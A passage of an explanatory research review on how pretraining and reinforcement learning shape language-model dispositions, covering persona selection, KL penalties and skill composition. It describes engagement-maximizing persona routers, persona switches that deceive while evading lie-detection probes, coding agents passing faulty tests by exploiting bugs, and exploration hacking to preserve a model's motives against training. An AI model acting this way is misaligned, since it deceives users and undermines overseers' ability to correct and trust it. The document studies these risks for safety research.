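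This answer is convincing for an agent that can already sustain a long deception with little effort. It is weaker for a language model that starts out fairly honest, because training changes it in small steps. A clumsy schemer gets caught and loses reward, so a model moving from honesty to skillful scheming may score worse along the way. Much then depends on how reliable oversight is early in training.

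Byrnes's version is about dispositions and also about where competence comes from. It predicts that, as a model learns more of what it can do from outcomes, its consideration for people will survive only where dropping it would cost reward. On the selection view, a considerate character should stay considerate when nobody is checking. When a commenter asked whether he would change his mind if models remained benign after reinforcement learning came to dominate, Byrnes said that the relevant measure was its influence on the model and not its share of compute. He then named some results that would confuse him, which he considers weaker than changing his mind:

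| Result | Would he be confused? |
| --- | --- |
| A company skips pretraining, uses only reinforcement learning from random weights, and gets a model that is not psychopathic | Definitely |
| Reinforcement learning makes the chain of thought unrecognizable in any language, and the model is still not psychopathic | Probably |
| Trained models achieve results that are astronomically improbable for the base model (he suggests 10⁻¹⁰⁰), however cleverly one samples from it | Maybe |

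### Goals that belong to no character

In the most extreme version of this view, the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. Internet culture depicts such a model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a smiling mask that represents the Assistant. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare it to an actor who, while playing Hamlet, has the prince call for higher pay for actors. Unlike an actor, though, a shoggoth need not have a human psychology. The precedent for agency without a character is the chess and Go programs that learned from scratch.

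On this view, reinforcement learning gives the model new mechanisms as well as new dispositions. If that is right, the model's goals should show up outside the Assistant's turns, and in sufficiently unusual situations the model may drop the character altogether. The persona selection paper reports little sign of this. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model treated them as part of a programming notebook file and filled in the rest of the file's metadata. A base model might have done the same, and nothing in the output suggested an agent with plans.

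The exceptions include the coin flips that came up the way the Assistant would have liked. In another test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, again with no user and no Assistant. The model changed the subject every time. A supporter of the shoggoth view can say that the language model has taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's, but another explanation is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. Anthropic's researchers don't think these observations help much in choosing between these explanations. A goal that conflicted with the Assistant's preferences would be much better evidence for a shoggoth, and they report none.

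The router is a more modest proposal. Here the model always writes as some persona, but training has built a mechanism that chooses which one, and the choices serve a goal that none of the personas has. In the paper's example, developers train an assistant to maximize user engagement. The model learns to maintain several personas with different personalities and interests, to keep estimating the probability that the user is getting bored, and to switch personas when it gets high enough.

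Some invented numbers show why outcome-based training might favor this. Suppose the user has a 2 percent chance of leaving after each of a persona's first ten messages, and a 20 percent chance after each later one because the persona has gone stale. With one persona, a conversation lasts about 13 messages on average. If a second persona takes over after ten messages and a third after twenty, it lasts about 25. If the reward is the length of the conversation, rollouts that happen to contain well-timed switches will usually score higher, so training will make the switches more likely. The personas might be a joker, a debating partner and a sympathetic listener. Each could be sincere and not care how long the user stays, even though the system as a whole would act as though it wanted to keep the user there.

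Anthropic's researchers describe this kind of agency as limited. The router may be simple pattern-matching even if the personas are very intelligent, so it may work poorly in situations unlike those in training. Its goals should be easy to guess from the training objective, and it can never act outside the personas, because every passage it produces comes from one of them. A commenter asked why there should be nothing between a crude router and a full shoggoth, and suggested that routers might become more sophisticated with more post-training. Marks agreed that the paper's examples were only points on a spectrum. If routers do become more sophisticated that way, these limits fit models with a little post-training better than models with a lot.

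On the router view, each reply still fits some character learned in pretraining, but the mechanism that links the replies does not. The view predicts that the Assistant's personality will change in response to cues relevant to what training rewarded, such as signs that the user is bored, even when nothing in the conversation suggests that the Assistant is a different sort of character. It also predicts that questioning the Assistant will not reveal the goal. If someone asked the sympathetic listener whether it was trying to prolong the conversation, it could sincerely say no.

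No clear case of an engagement router is known. One commenter raised GPT-4o as a possible case, describing the OpenAI model's relationships with some users as parasitic and guessing that it had learned much of this behavior from training for engagement. But many books contain flatterers and cult recruiters, so a single manipulative character could explain the same behavior.

The switch between Alice and Bob, described earlier, is a router that produces deception although neither character lies. Suppose researchers try to detect lying by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on cases where the Assistant knowingly says something false. The probe might recognize an Alice who lies, but it could easily miss the switch to Bob, because he isn't concealing anything. A commenter under the post proposed testing this. Another noted that the model for the test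 would be easy to build, because experiments such as the one with the two Terminators had already shown that fine-tuning readily produces a persona that changes with the context. That commenter also suspected that careless outcome-based training would produce such a switch even if nobody intended it.

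## The view that pretraining decides what reinforcement learning finds

The starting-point view is based on the fact that reward can strengthen a behavior only after the model has tried it. This is as true of switching personas or gathering resources as it is of solving equations, so how training proceeds, and often what it produces, should depend on the model's initial habits.

### Two strategies with equal reward

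In reinforcement learning (RL), exploration means trying actions to discover which ones earn reward. A language model usually explores just by sampling rollouts from its own output distribution. Pretraining therefore acts as an exploration prior that sets how often the model tries each strategy at the start of RL.

Suppose two strategies always solve a problem and all others fail. The model uses one of them in 5 percent of rollouts and the other in 0.05 percent. A strategy with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ rollouts with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

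| | Common strategy (5%) | Rare strategy (0.05%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of appearing in 4 rollouts | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| Chance of appearing in 64 rollouts | 96.2% | 3.2% |
| Expected appearances in 64 rollouts | 3.2 | 0.032 |

The gap then widens, even though both strategies earn a reward of 1. In the simplest model of training, each strategy $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. The average update changes the score in proportion to $p_i(R_i-\bar{R})$, where $R_i$ is the strategy's reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all rollouts. The common strategy starts out 100 times as likely as the rare one, so its score at first rises 100 times as fast. If training follows these updates, the rare strategy's probability rises to about 0.12 percent by the time half of all rollouts succeed, then falls to about 0.02 percent by the time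 99 percent succeed.

The calculation shows how an early lead can determine which of two equally good strategies a model ends up using. In a real network, however, strategies share weights, so reinforcing one may also make the other more likely.

### Changing what the model tries

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with four rollouts per problem. Qwen ended at about 60 percent accuracy and Llama at 30 percent.

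To explain the difference, the researchers examined four habits: checking intermediate results (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), splitting a problem into steps, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more often. Both habits remained rare in Llama throughout training.

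Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the habits caused the gains. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when the solutions displayed the habits but were all wrong. When the priming examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, accuracy stayed at about 30 to 35 percent. Priming seems to have helped by changing what Llama tried, since wrong solutions can't have taught it the answers.

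Whether a habit survived reinforcement learning depended partly on which other habits the model started with. In a model primed with all four, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two, working backward and splitting problems into steps. Those two survived when the priming had paired them only with backtracking.

Before reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical documents rich in the four habits, and trained a control on documents that mostly lacked them. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on the rich set improved about as much as Qwen, while the control improved little. One Qwen model had rewritten both sets of documents into the same format, so neither the format nor the rewriting explains the difference.

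A Carnegie Mellon study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), controlled the data in every phase of training. Its models could apply their reasoning to rare contexts only if pretraining had included examples of them, though a small amount was enough. With the same total compute, midtraining (further training on documents between pretraining and later stages) followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes similar gains from earlier midtraining work, but cautions that experiments with inserted reasoning habits had used only small datasets and narrow tasks.

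### Starting frequency is not enough

If reinforcement learning simply amplified the most common successful habit, one could predict the outcome by sampling the starting model. An experiment with fully controlled pretraining suggests that it is harder than that. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models from scratch on mathematical documents mixed with sets of worked solutions. Each set had a recognizable format:

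- TinyGSM contained short programs written by GPT-3.5.
- OpenMathInstruct1 contained a different style of code, written by the model Mixtral.
- OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in ordinary language.

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems and rewarded only correct answers. Across the mixtures they tried, the model quickly settled on one format and largely dropped the others.

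In one 150-million-parameter model, 62 percent of the initial answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent were in the TinyGSM format. TinyGSM became the dominant format within the first pass over the training problems. The number of correct answers in each format could still explain this, because a format used less than half as often can receive more total reward if its answers are correct often enough.

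But Zhao and colleagues also trained a model that had seen OpenMathInstruct1 twice as many times. It started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. This time, however, the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant during reinforcement learning, and the model ended with lower accuracy than the first one. The extra exposure must have changed something that could not be seen in the initial mix. It may have made the OpenMathInstruct1 format easier to strengthen through small changes to the weights, much as the commenter on the persona selection post suggested for characters.

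The format a model settled on also depended on its size. With all three sets in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM, while a model with a billion parameters settled on ordinary language. At the start, ordinary language was the larger model's least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in words. If so, how quickly a strategy improves with training may matter more than its initial success rate.

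These results support the claim that pretraining decides what reinforcement learning finds, but they weaken the claim that anyone can predict the outcome from the starting model. A developer who saw a harmless persona in 62 percent of samples and a harmful one in 28 percent could not assume that the harmless one would dominate after training.

### Rewards that carry no information

A more extreme test is to remove the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose pretraining emphasized mathematics, with several substitutes for a correct-answer reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, began at 49.4 percent.

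| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then predicts its output without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 percent of its answers before training. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that used code reasoning to as much as 95.6 percent. Forcing the model to open with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its accuracy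 by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already fine-tuned, by 21.6 points. Spurious rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and sometimes harmed them.

The random reward strengthens a habit through GRPO's clipping rule. Under this rule, a token with a probability of 1 percent stops gaining from a batch once it reaches 1.2 percent. The limit for a token at 90 percent would be 108 percent, so clipping never restrains its rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but clipping cuts short more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens, so likely tokens gain. Runs without clipping did not show the same steady gains within 650 steps, and their accuracy rose or fell depending on the random seed.

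In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen had memorized much of the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word. They then trained and tested Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

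Memorization probably explains a good part of the MATH-500 result. Even in Shao and colleagues' data, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data ended. But long arithmetic is a narrow test, and choosing a better strategy may not help much on it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although that model almost never reasoned in code.

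The mechanism is also in dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers that switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. On all these accounts, the reward strengthens something the model already had before reinforcement learning. This is worrying for dispositions because a habit can grow under an unrelated reward, and a developer who checked only what the reward favored would not expect it.

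### From skills to motives

The experiments so far concern ways of solving problems, which researchers can count in the text of a rollout. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the argument to motives. It distinguishes exploration over actions (what the model does) from exploration over motivations (why the model does it and how it sees itself at the time). The essay uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the model, not felt desires. These features help the model simulate a persona, they influence its actions, and they stay partly the same across situations.

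Many motives can produce the same rewarded behavior. In one of the essay's examples, a model playing a corporate negotiation game can close the same deal through honest collaboration, flattery or subtle coercion. A model that is nice and a model that only pretends to be nice may even produce identical text in training, so the reward strengthens whichever motive was active.

Suppose a coding agent passes a faulty test by exploiting a bug. In one rollout, it reasons that the environment is confusing and that this seems to be what the user needs. In another, it reasons that it has found an exploit. Both rollouts pass and get the same advantage. Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, it reinforces the stated motive as much as the code that passes the test. If the first kind of reasoning accompanies 95 percent of the successes, training will mostly reinforce that kind. When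 the model doesn't write down its motive, the update can still strengthen the internal features that led to the act, but outsiders will find it harder to identify them.

The essay cites several results that fit this account. Emergent misalignment largely disappears when the training data presents the bad behavior as educational. Inoculation prompts, which explicitly request the bad behavior, can change how a model generalizes from reinforcement learning even when its behavior in training stays the same. Training only on correct outcomes can still increase reward hacking if the reasoning in the examples dwells on exploits. The essay calls this evidence "suggestive rather than decisive" because none of the experiments separates the effect of motives from the effects of actions or the prompts themselves.

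Motives also differ from problem-solving strategies in that a model might protect them. In a demonstration mentioned in the essay, a model used exploration hacking, which means deliberately controlling what it tries during training. It produced high-reward rollouts that also expressed its preferred motives, so that training would reinforce both. If a capable model did this unprompted, its initial motives could last much longer than they would by chance.

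### Does a long run forget where it started?

One objection to this view is that a rare strategy needs to appear only a few times, because training will eventually favor it if it earns more reward than the common one. A strategy sampled at a constant rate of 0.05 percent, with 64 rollouts per problem, would appear in about 315 of 10,000 problems. Suppose the common strategy succeeds 80 percent of the time and the rare one always does. Once the common strategy dominates, the average reward is about 0.8, so the common strategy has almost no advantage left, while the rare one is still reinforced each time it appears. Pretraining would then mainly have determined how long the discovery took. By contrast, a strategy that the model tries once in a million rollouts would probably not appear in those 10,000 problems.

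In some experiments, reinforcement learning changed a model's initial habits. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2 percent of its answers, although its accuracy was 39.9 percent with code and 61.5 percent without. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards moved it toward ordinary language, and problems where it made that switch accounted for 93.9 percent of its average gain across the rewards that changed its strategy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards first increased the use of code and later reduced it as the model got better at reasoning in words, so stopping the run early would have made the original habit look permanent.

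In both cases, though, the alternative was fairly common from the start, making up about 8 percent of one model's answers and 35 percent of the other's. The small model in *Echo Chamber* that settled on the less accurate format did not recover, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to settle on a better strategy that the model can already use, at least over runs of that length.

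For motives, the objection depends on how closely their rewards match. If two motives lead to the same acts throughout training, the reward does not push the model from one to the other, however long training lasts. Random drift could still change the balance between them, but the result would not reflect the tasks. But over a long enough run, few motives will earn exactly the same reward. An agent that wants to help and an agent that wants a high score behave alike until the grader makes a mistake, and then the second one earns more. If that happens in one task in a hundred, the difference is small, but training repeats it many times.

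*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* shares some of these doubts. It warns that a character can drift unpredictably once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and that a model might learn to rationalize, explaining its actions by good intentions while other motives drive them. It replies that encouraging a good motive need not block any reward, so training creates less pressure to work around it. This is convincing when the good motive scores as well as its rivals. When a grader rewards cheating more than honest work, an honest motive does block some reward unless the model can see the exploit as permitted, which inoculation prompts are meant to make possible.

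These experiments don't show what happens in very long runs. Gandhi and colleagues trained for 250 steps and Shao and colleagues mostly for 300, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the amounts of compute used in open-source training. A direct test would take two copies of a base model and continue pretraining one on stories about programmers who pass tests because they care about the user, and the other on stories about programmers who pass the same tests for the score. Both copies would then go through identical reinforcement learning. At regular intervals, researchers would give them tasks outside training where the two motives lead to different behavior. If the copies behaved more and more alike as training went on, reinforcement learning would be erasing the effect of the earlier stories. If they reached the same score but kept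 behaving differently on those tasks, pretraining would still be determining the motive.

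## Can learning from a model's own samples only reweight them?

A stronger claim than the starting-point view would settle much of the dispute in favor of the selection view. It holds that training on a model's own samples can only change their proportions. The argument is:

1. In on-policy training, a model learns only from rollouts that it samples itself.
2. It never samples a rollout to which it gives probability zero, so reward can never make such a rollout more likely.
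3. Each update therefore only shifts probability among outputs that the model could already produce.
4. A long run is a series of such updates, so the final model can produce only what the starting model could, in different proportions.
5. The starting model's outputs come from characters it learned in pretraining, so the final model's dispositions are those of some mixture of these characters.

The opening claim is roughly true of GRPO, though a slightly older copy of the model usually does the sampling. But when an agent works on a computer, the rollout also includes error messages and file contents, and the model has to respond to them. Training can therefore put the model in situations it would rarely have written itself. The best support for the remaining steps is mathematical.

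### What the objective asks for

When the objective includes a KL penalty, the best possible model has an exact formula. For a prompt $x$, it is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this model is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective for any model $\pi$ gives:

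$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence, so the optimal policy is a posterior. The KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces only a modest update.

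The formula gets simpler when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. If the reference model succeeds with probability $s$, the optimum succeeds with probability $s^*$, where:

$$\log\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The quantity on the left is the log-odds of success, so the objective adds exactly $1/\beta$ to the log-odds. It also multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. As $\beta$ falls toward zero, the probability of failure goes to zero and the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on success, which is the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every failure.

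This limit closely matches the selection view. Suppose a careful programmer produces 90 percent of the reference model's attempts at a task and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while a cheat produces the other 10 percent and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Conditioning on success changes their shares to 82 and 18 percent. It adds no new character, although it does remove the careful programmer's failed attempts.

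*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) proves that this ideal update can never lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Real training sometimes lowers it, so real training must differ from the ideal update.

The formula does not keep rare behavior rare, either. The table shows how often the optimum would succeed for three starting rates.

| $\beta$ | Starts at 1 in 4 | Starts at 1 in 10,000 | Starts at 1 in 10²⁰ |
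| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.027% | 3 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 69% | 2 in 10¹⁶ |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the model that maximizes the objective almost always shows a behavior that the reference model would show once in 10²⁰ samples. But training has no realistic chance of sampling that behavior.

### When the penalty is exactly zero

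Without the penalty, the objective is just the average score, and every model that always answers correctly is optimal. One such model might vary its solutions as the reference model did, while another might repeat a single solution or write all of them in a style that the reference model would use once in a billion samples. These models all get the same average score, so the path of training determines which one emerges. Korbak and colleagues call the loss of variety distribution collapse. They point out that when one response has the highest reward, neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent collapse, because any probability on other responses lowers the average score.

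Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method in 20 percent of attempts and by a rarer one in 5 percent. Conditioning on success would keep the common method's share of successes at 80 percent. In the simple score model from the previous section, with no penalty, that share rises to about 98 percent by the time the model succeeds in 99 percent of attempts. Both outcomes are close to optimal, but only conditioning preserves the reference model's proportions.

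### Why exact support excludes nothing

Wu and colleagues note that softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, never gives exactly zero for a finite score. The model therefore gives almost any string some probability. A model can't learn from a rollout that has zero probability, but this excludes rollouts only if the sampling software discards unlikely tokens.

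Calling one model a reweighting of another is similarly uninformative on its own, because the description fits any two models that give every string some probability. It would fit even a model that almost always answered in an invented language. The claim becomes informative only if it limits how large the weights can become or specifies which outputs must gain probability together. The closed-form optimum meets the second condition, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

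Practical support sets a limit, but it is hard to measure for rare behavior. If a model fails a problem in all of 8,192 independent samples, Wu and colleagues calculate that its success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence. A training run with 64 rollouts on each of 10,000 problems produces 640,000 in total, so it can sample behavior that a careful evaluation missed.

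An update also changes the probability of outputs that the model never sampled. When training makes one token less likely, the others at that position must become more likely in total, whether or not they appeared in a rollout. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on code can change what it says about history. The earlier experiment with archaic bird names shows that such changes can extend far beyond the training data, although it used written examples rather than reward. Some of a trained model's dispositions could therefore be side effects that were never themselves rewarded or penalized.

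### How small updates add up

A trait that appears in 1 of 10,000 rollouts has log-odds of about −9.2, which must rise by 9.2 for the trait to appear in half of rollouts. If each step adds 0.05, that takes about 184 steps. The first step raises the trait's frequency from 0.0100 to 0.0105 percent, and after 92 steps it is about 1 percent. Someone comparing neighboring checkpoints would see little change for most of those steps.

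The constant pace overstates how fast a rare behavior grows, because a model gets few chances to learn from it. In the simple score model, the average gain in log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's current frequency. Suppose only the trait earns the reward, it always does so, and the gain peaks at 0.05 per step when $p$ is one half. The climb then takes about 50,000 steps, 45,000 of them to get from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages, which shortens the climb to roughly 13,000 steps with groups of 64. But a trait that starts at 1 in 100 takes only about 540 steps even without those larger advantages. Compounding therefore weakens the claim that a long run can't get far from where it started, but it also gives proponents of the starting-point view a reason to care about small differences in pretraining.

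The frequency of a combination of traits can rise by a much larger factor than that of any single trait. Suppose five independent traits each appear once in 10,000 rollouts. All five would occur together once in 10²⁰ rollouts, so training would never produce the combination if only the complete set earned reward. If each trait earns reward separately, training can make them more common one at a time or all at once. Once each appears in half of rollouts, all five occur together in one rollout out of 32, if they are still independent.

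The figure of once in 10²⁰ samples assumes that the five traits are independent. If they belonged to one familiar character, they would already occur together far more often, and reinforcing one would tend to make the others more common too. That is roughly what happened when training on insecure code made a model hostile in conversation. Separate rewards for unrelated traits could instead produce a combination that no character in the pretraining text had. Such a combination might be predictable from the reward scheme, but not from knowledge of those characters.

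### Experiments on combining skills

Researchers have tested a similar process with skills, where they can control what the model knew beforehand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that errors compound across steps. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70 percent, it solves the whole problem 16.8 percent of the time, about 70 times as often.

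Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They conclude that improving at individual steps can give a model a new capability even if it learns no new knowledge. They also found that some skills got worse as average reward rose.

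However, their definition of incapability is fairly lenient. They treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3 percent, a threshold they derive from zero successes in 128 samples. A model with a 0.24 percent success rate would still solve the five-step problem at least once in 27 percent of sets of 128 samples, and in 92 percent of sets of 1,024. Many would call a gain from that starting rate an improvement in reliability.

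Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested composition more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a model to predict what each of several functions does to a string. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles it, applying them in that order to "abc" gives "cbacba". After reinforcement learning on compositions, the model could solve combinations it had not seen, including some with more functions than any in training. The ability also transferred to another task for which the model knew only the basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

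But Yuan and colleagues say in their summary that reinforcement learning on the basic skills alone did not teach the model to compose them. This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models trained only on single steps. A likely explanation is that the longer algebra problems mostly required carrying a result forward and repeating a familiar operation, which the models may already have known how to do.

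Other studies suggest that composition often needs some help:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. They often exceeded 69 percent accuracy on each skill but mostly failed when a problem required both.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended composition to problems with three to five parts if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the model had the individual skills. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues.
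- *Composition-RL* (2026) compared ordinary training problems with pairs of problems in which the answer to one feeds into the next. On chains of three, training on pairs raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 40.3 to 69.4 percent, and of a 30-billion-parameter model from 58.5 to 78.4 percent.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that a model could combine programming skills it had learned separately, but it stayed near zero on problems that called for a qualitatively different solution. The paper suggests that merging pieces of code is easier than inventing new steps of reasoning.

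Reinforcement learning seems best at teaching a model to combine skills when the model already does so occasionally, or when the training tasks require it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that the shape of the combination also matters. On the Countdown number game, their models learned new arrangements of arithmetic steps, but mastered shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones.

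### Watching a new strategy form

These results leave open whether the model builds a new procedure or carries out its old steps more reliably. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed an artificial task in which they could check every step. They trained a model from scratch on chains of rewriting rules. A rule might expand b into dff, or contract dff back into b. During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if its steps were in the right format and it ended with the correct symbol, even if the steps broke the rules.

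On the harder problems, the ordinary solution was too long for the token limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The model did this by learning shortcuts. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model could learn to contract bae directly to a. The pretraining data contained only the individual rules. Shortcuts became more common from around training iteration 5,000 and overtook ordinary contractions by about 12,500. The model increasingly reused shortcuts it had already found, so they were more than lucky guesses.

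For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own successful rollouts. It improved faster at first but then leveled off, and it produced many more invalid rewrites. Imitation copies every step of a successful rollout, including any invalid ones. GRPO also learns from failures, so if an invalid step appears in 20 percent of the successes but 60 percent of the failures on the same problem, GRPO makes it less likely. But a forbidden shortcut that reliably reached the right answer would appear mostly in successes, and GRPO would reinforce it, so which new behaviors survive depends on the reward scheme.

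The main result also held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. Through reinforcement learning, it learned valid shortcuts that solved problems within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely solved in 1,024. But in the artificial task, the strategies emerged only in models that had already organized their basic steps into procedures for shortening a string during pretraining.

This is good evidence that a long training run can build strategies that the starting model would practically never produce in full. It is indirect evidence about character, because a shortcut, like the invented command language, is a skill and not a disposition. To test for a new disposition, researchers would need to reward its parts separately and then check whether the whole disposition appeared on tasks that rewarded none of them.

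### Why updates also narrow a model

Reinforcement learning often pushes a model toward what it already does most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren et al., 2025) traces this to the choice of each token. The most likely candidate appears most often in successful rollouts, so on average it gets the most reinforcement. Penalties can have a similar effect. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, and training penalizes the one at 10 percent. The update raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the score of the 70 percent candidate rises 3.5 times as much as that of the 20 percent candidate.

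Once one candidate for the next token dominates, more sampling does little to restore variety. If three candidates have probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent, 64 rollouts that reach this point will contain 2.9 different next tokens on average. At 99.9, 0.05 and 0.05 percent, they will contain about 1.06. In a small simulation with six correct sequences of actions, GRPO settled on one of them. A modified update that shared reinforcement among the most likely candidates kept all six and still answered correctly every time, so the narrowing depends on the training method.

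Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model's token choices more varied while making its final answers less varied. They measured entropy, which is higher when probability is more evenly spread, on five mathematics benchmarks. After a long run called ProRL, which started from an already distilled model, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

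This narrowing strengthens whichever persona gains an early lead, but the resulting character may not be ordinary, and could be the engineer who never takes a wrong turn.

### One update and a long run

The argument for reweighting shows that, in a single update, reward provides information only about the rollouts in that batch. The update can make other behavior more likely only by changing weights which that behavior shares with the rollouts, and pretraining largely determined what those weights did when reinforcement learning began. One small update is therefore very unlikely to give a model a fully formed disposition that it previously had almost no chance of showing.

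Over a long run, the argument limits how new behaviors can develop more than which ones can eventually appear. Each new behavior has to develop from something the current model does, but training keeps changing the model. If every stage on the way to a disposition earns more reward than the alternatives, the disposition can become common even if the starting model would never have shown it in full. If the disposition earns more reward only once it is complete, and lowers reward until then, training probably won't produce it. The tasks therefore matter as much as the starting model, because they determine which intermediate stages earn reward.

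## What the KL penalty holds in place and what happens without it

Besides the tasks and the starting model, the outcome of a long run also depends on whether developers use a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The penalty was standard when developers trained models on human preferences. Many recipes for reasoning models have since weakened or dropped it, mostly to get higher scores and save memory.

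### Why preference training needed it

In preference training, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then use it to score new answers during reinforcement learning. Its scores are reliable only for text that resembles the answers people compared. Pan and colleagues explain that the reward model increasingly has to extrapolate as training changes the language model.

Suppose people preferred courteous answers to curt ones, and the reward model learned to raise an answer's score slightly for each "thank you". Because nobody compared answers containing forty of them, the reward model may score such an answer above any sensible one. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are reliable.

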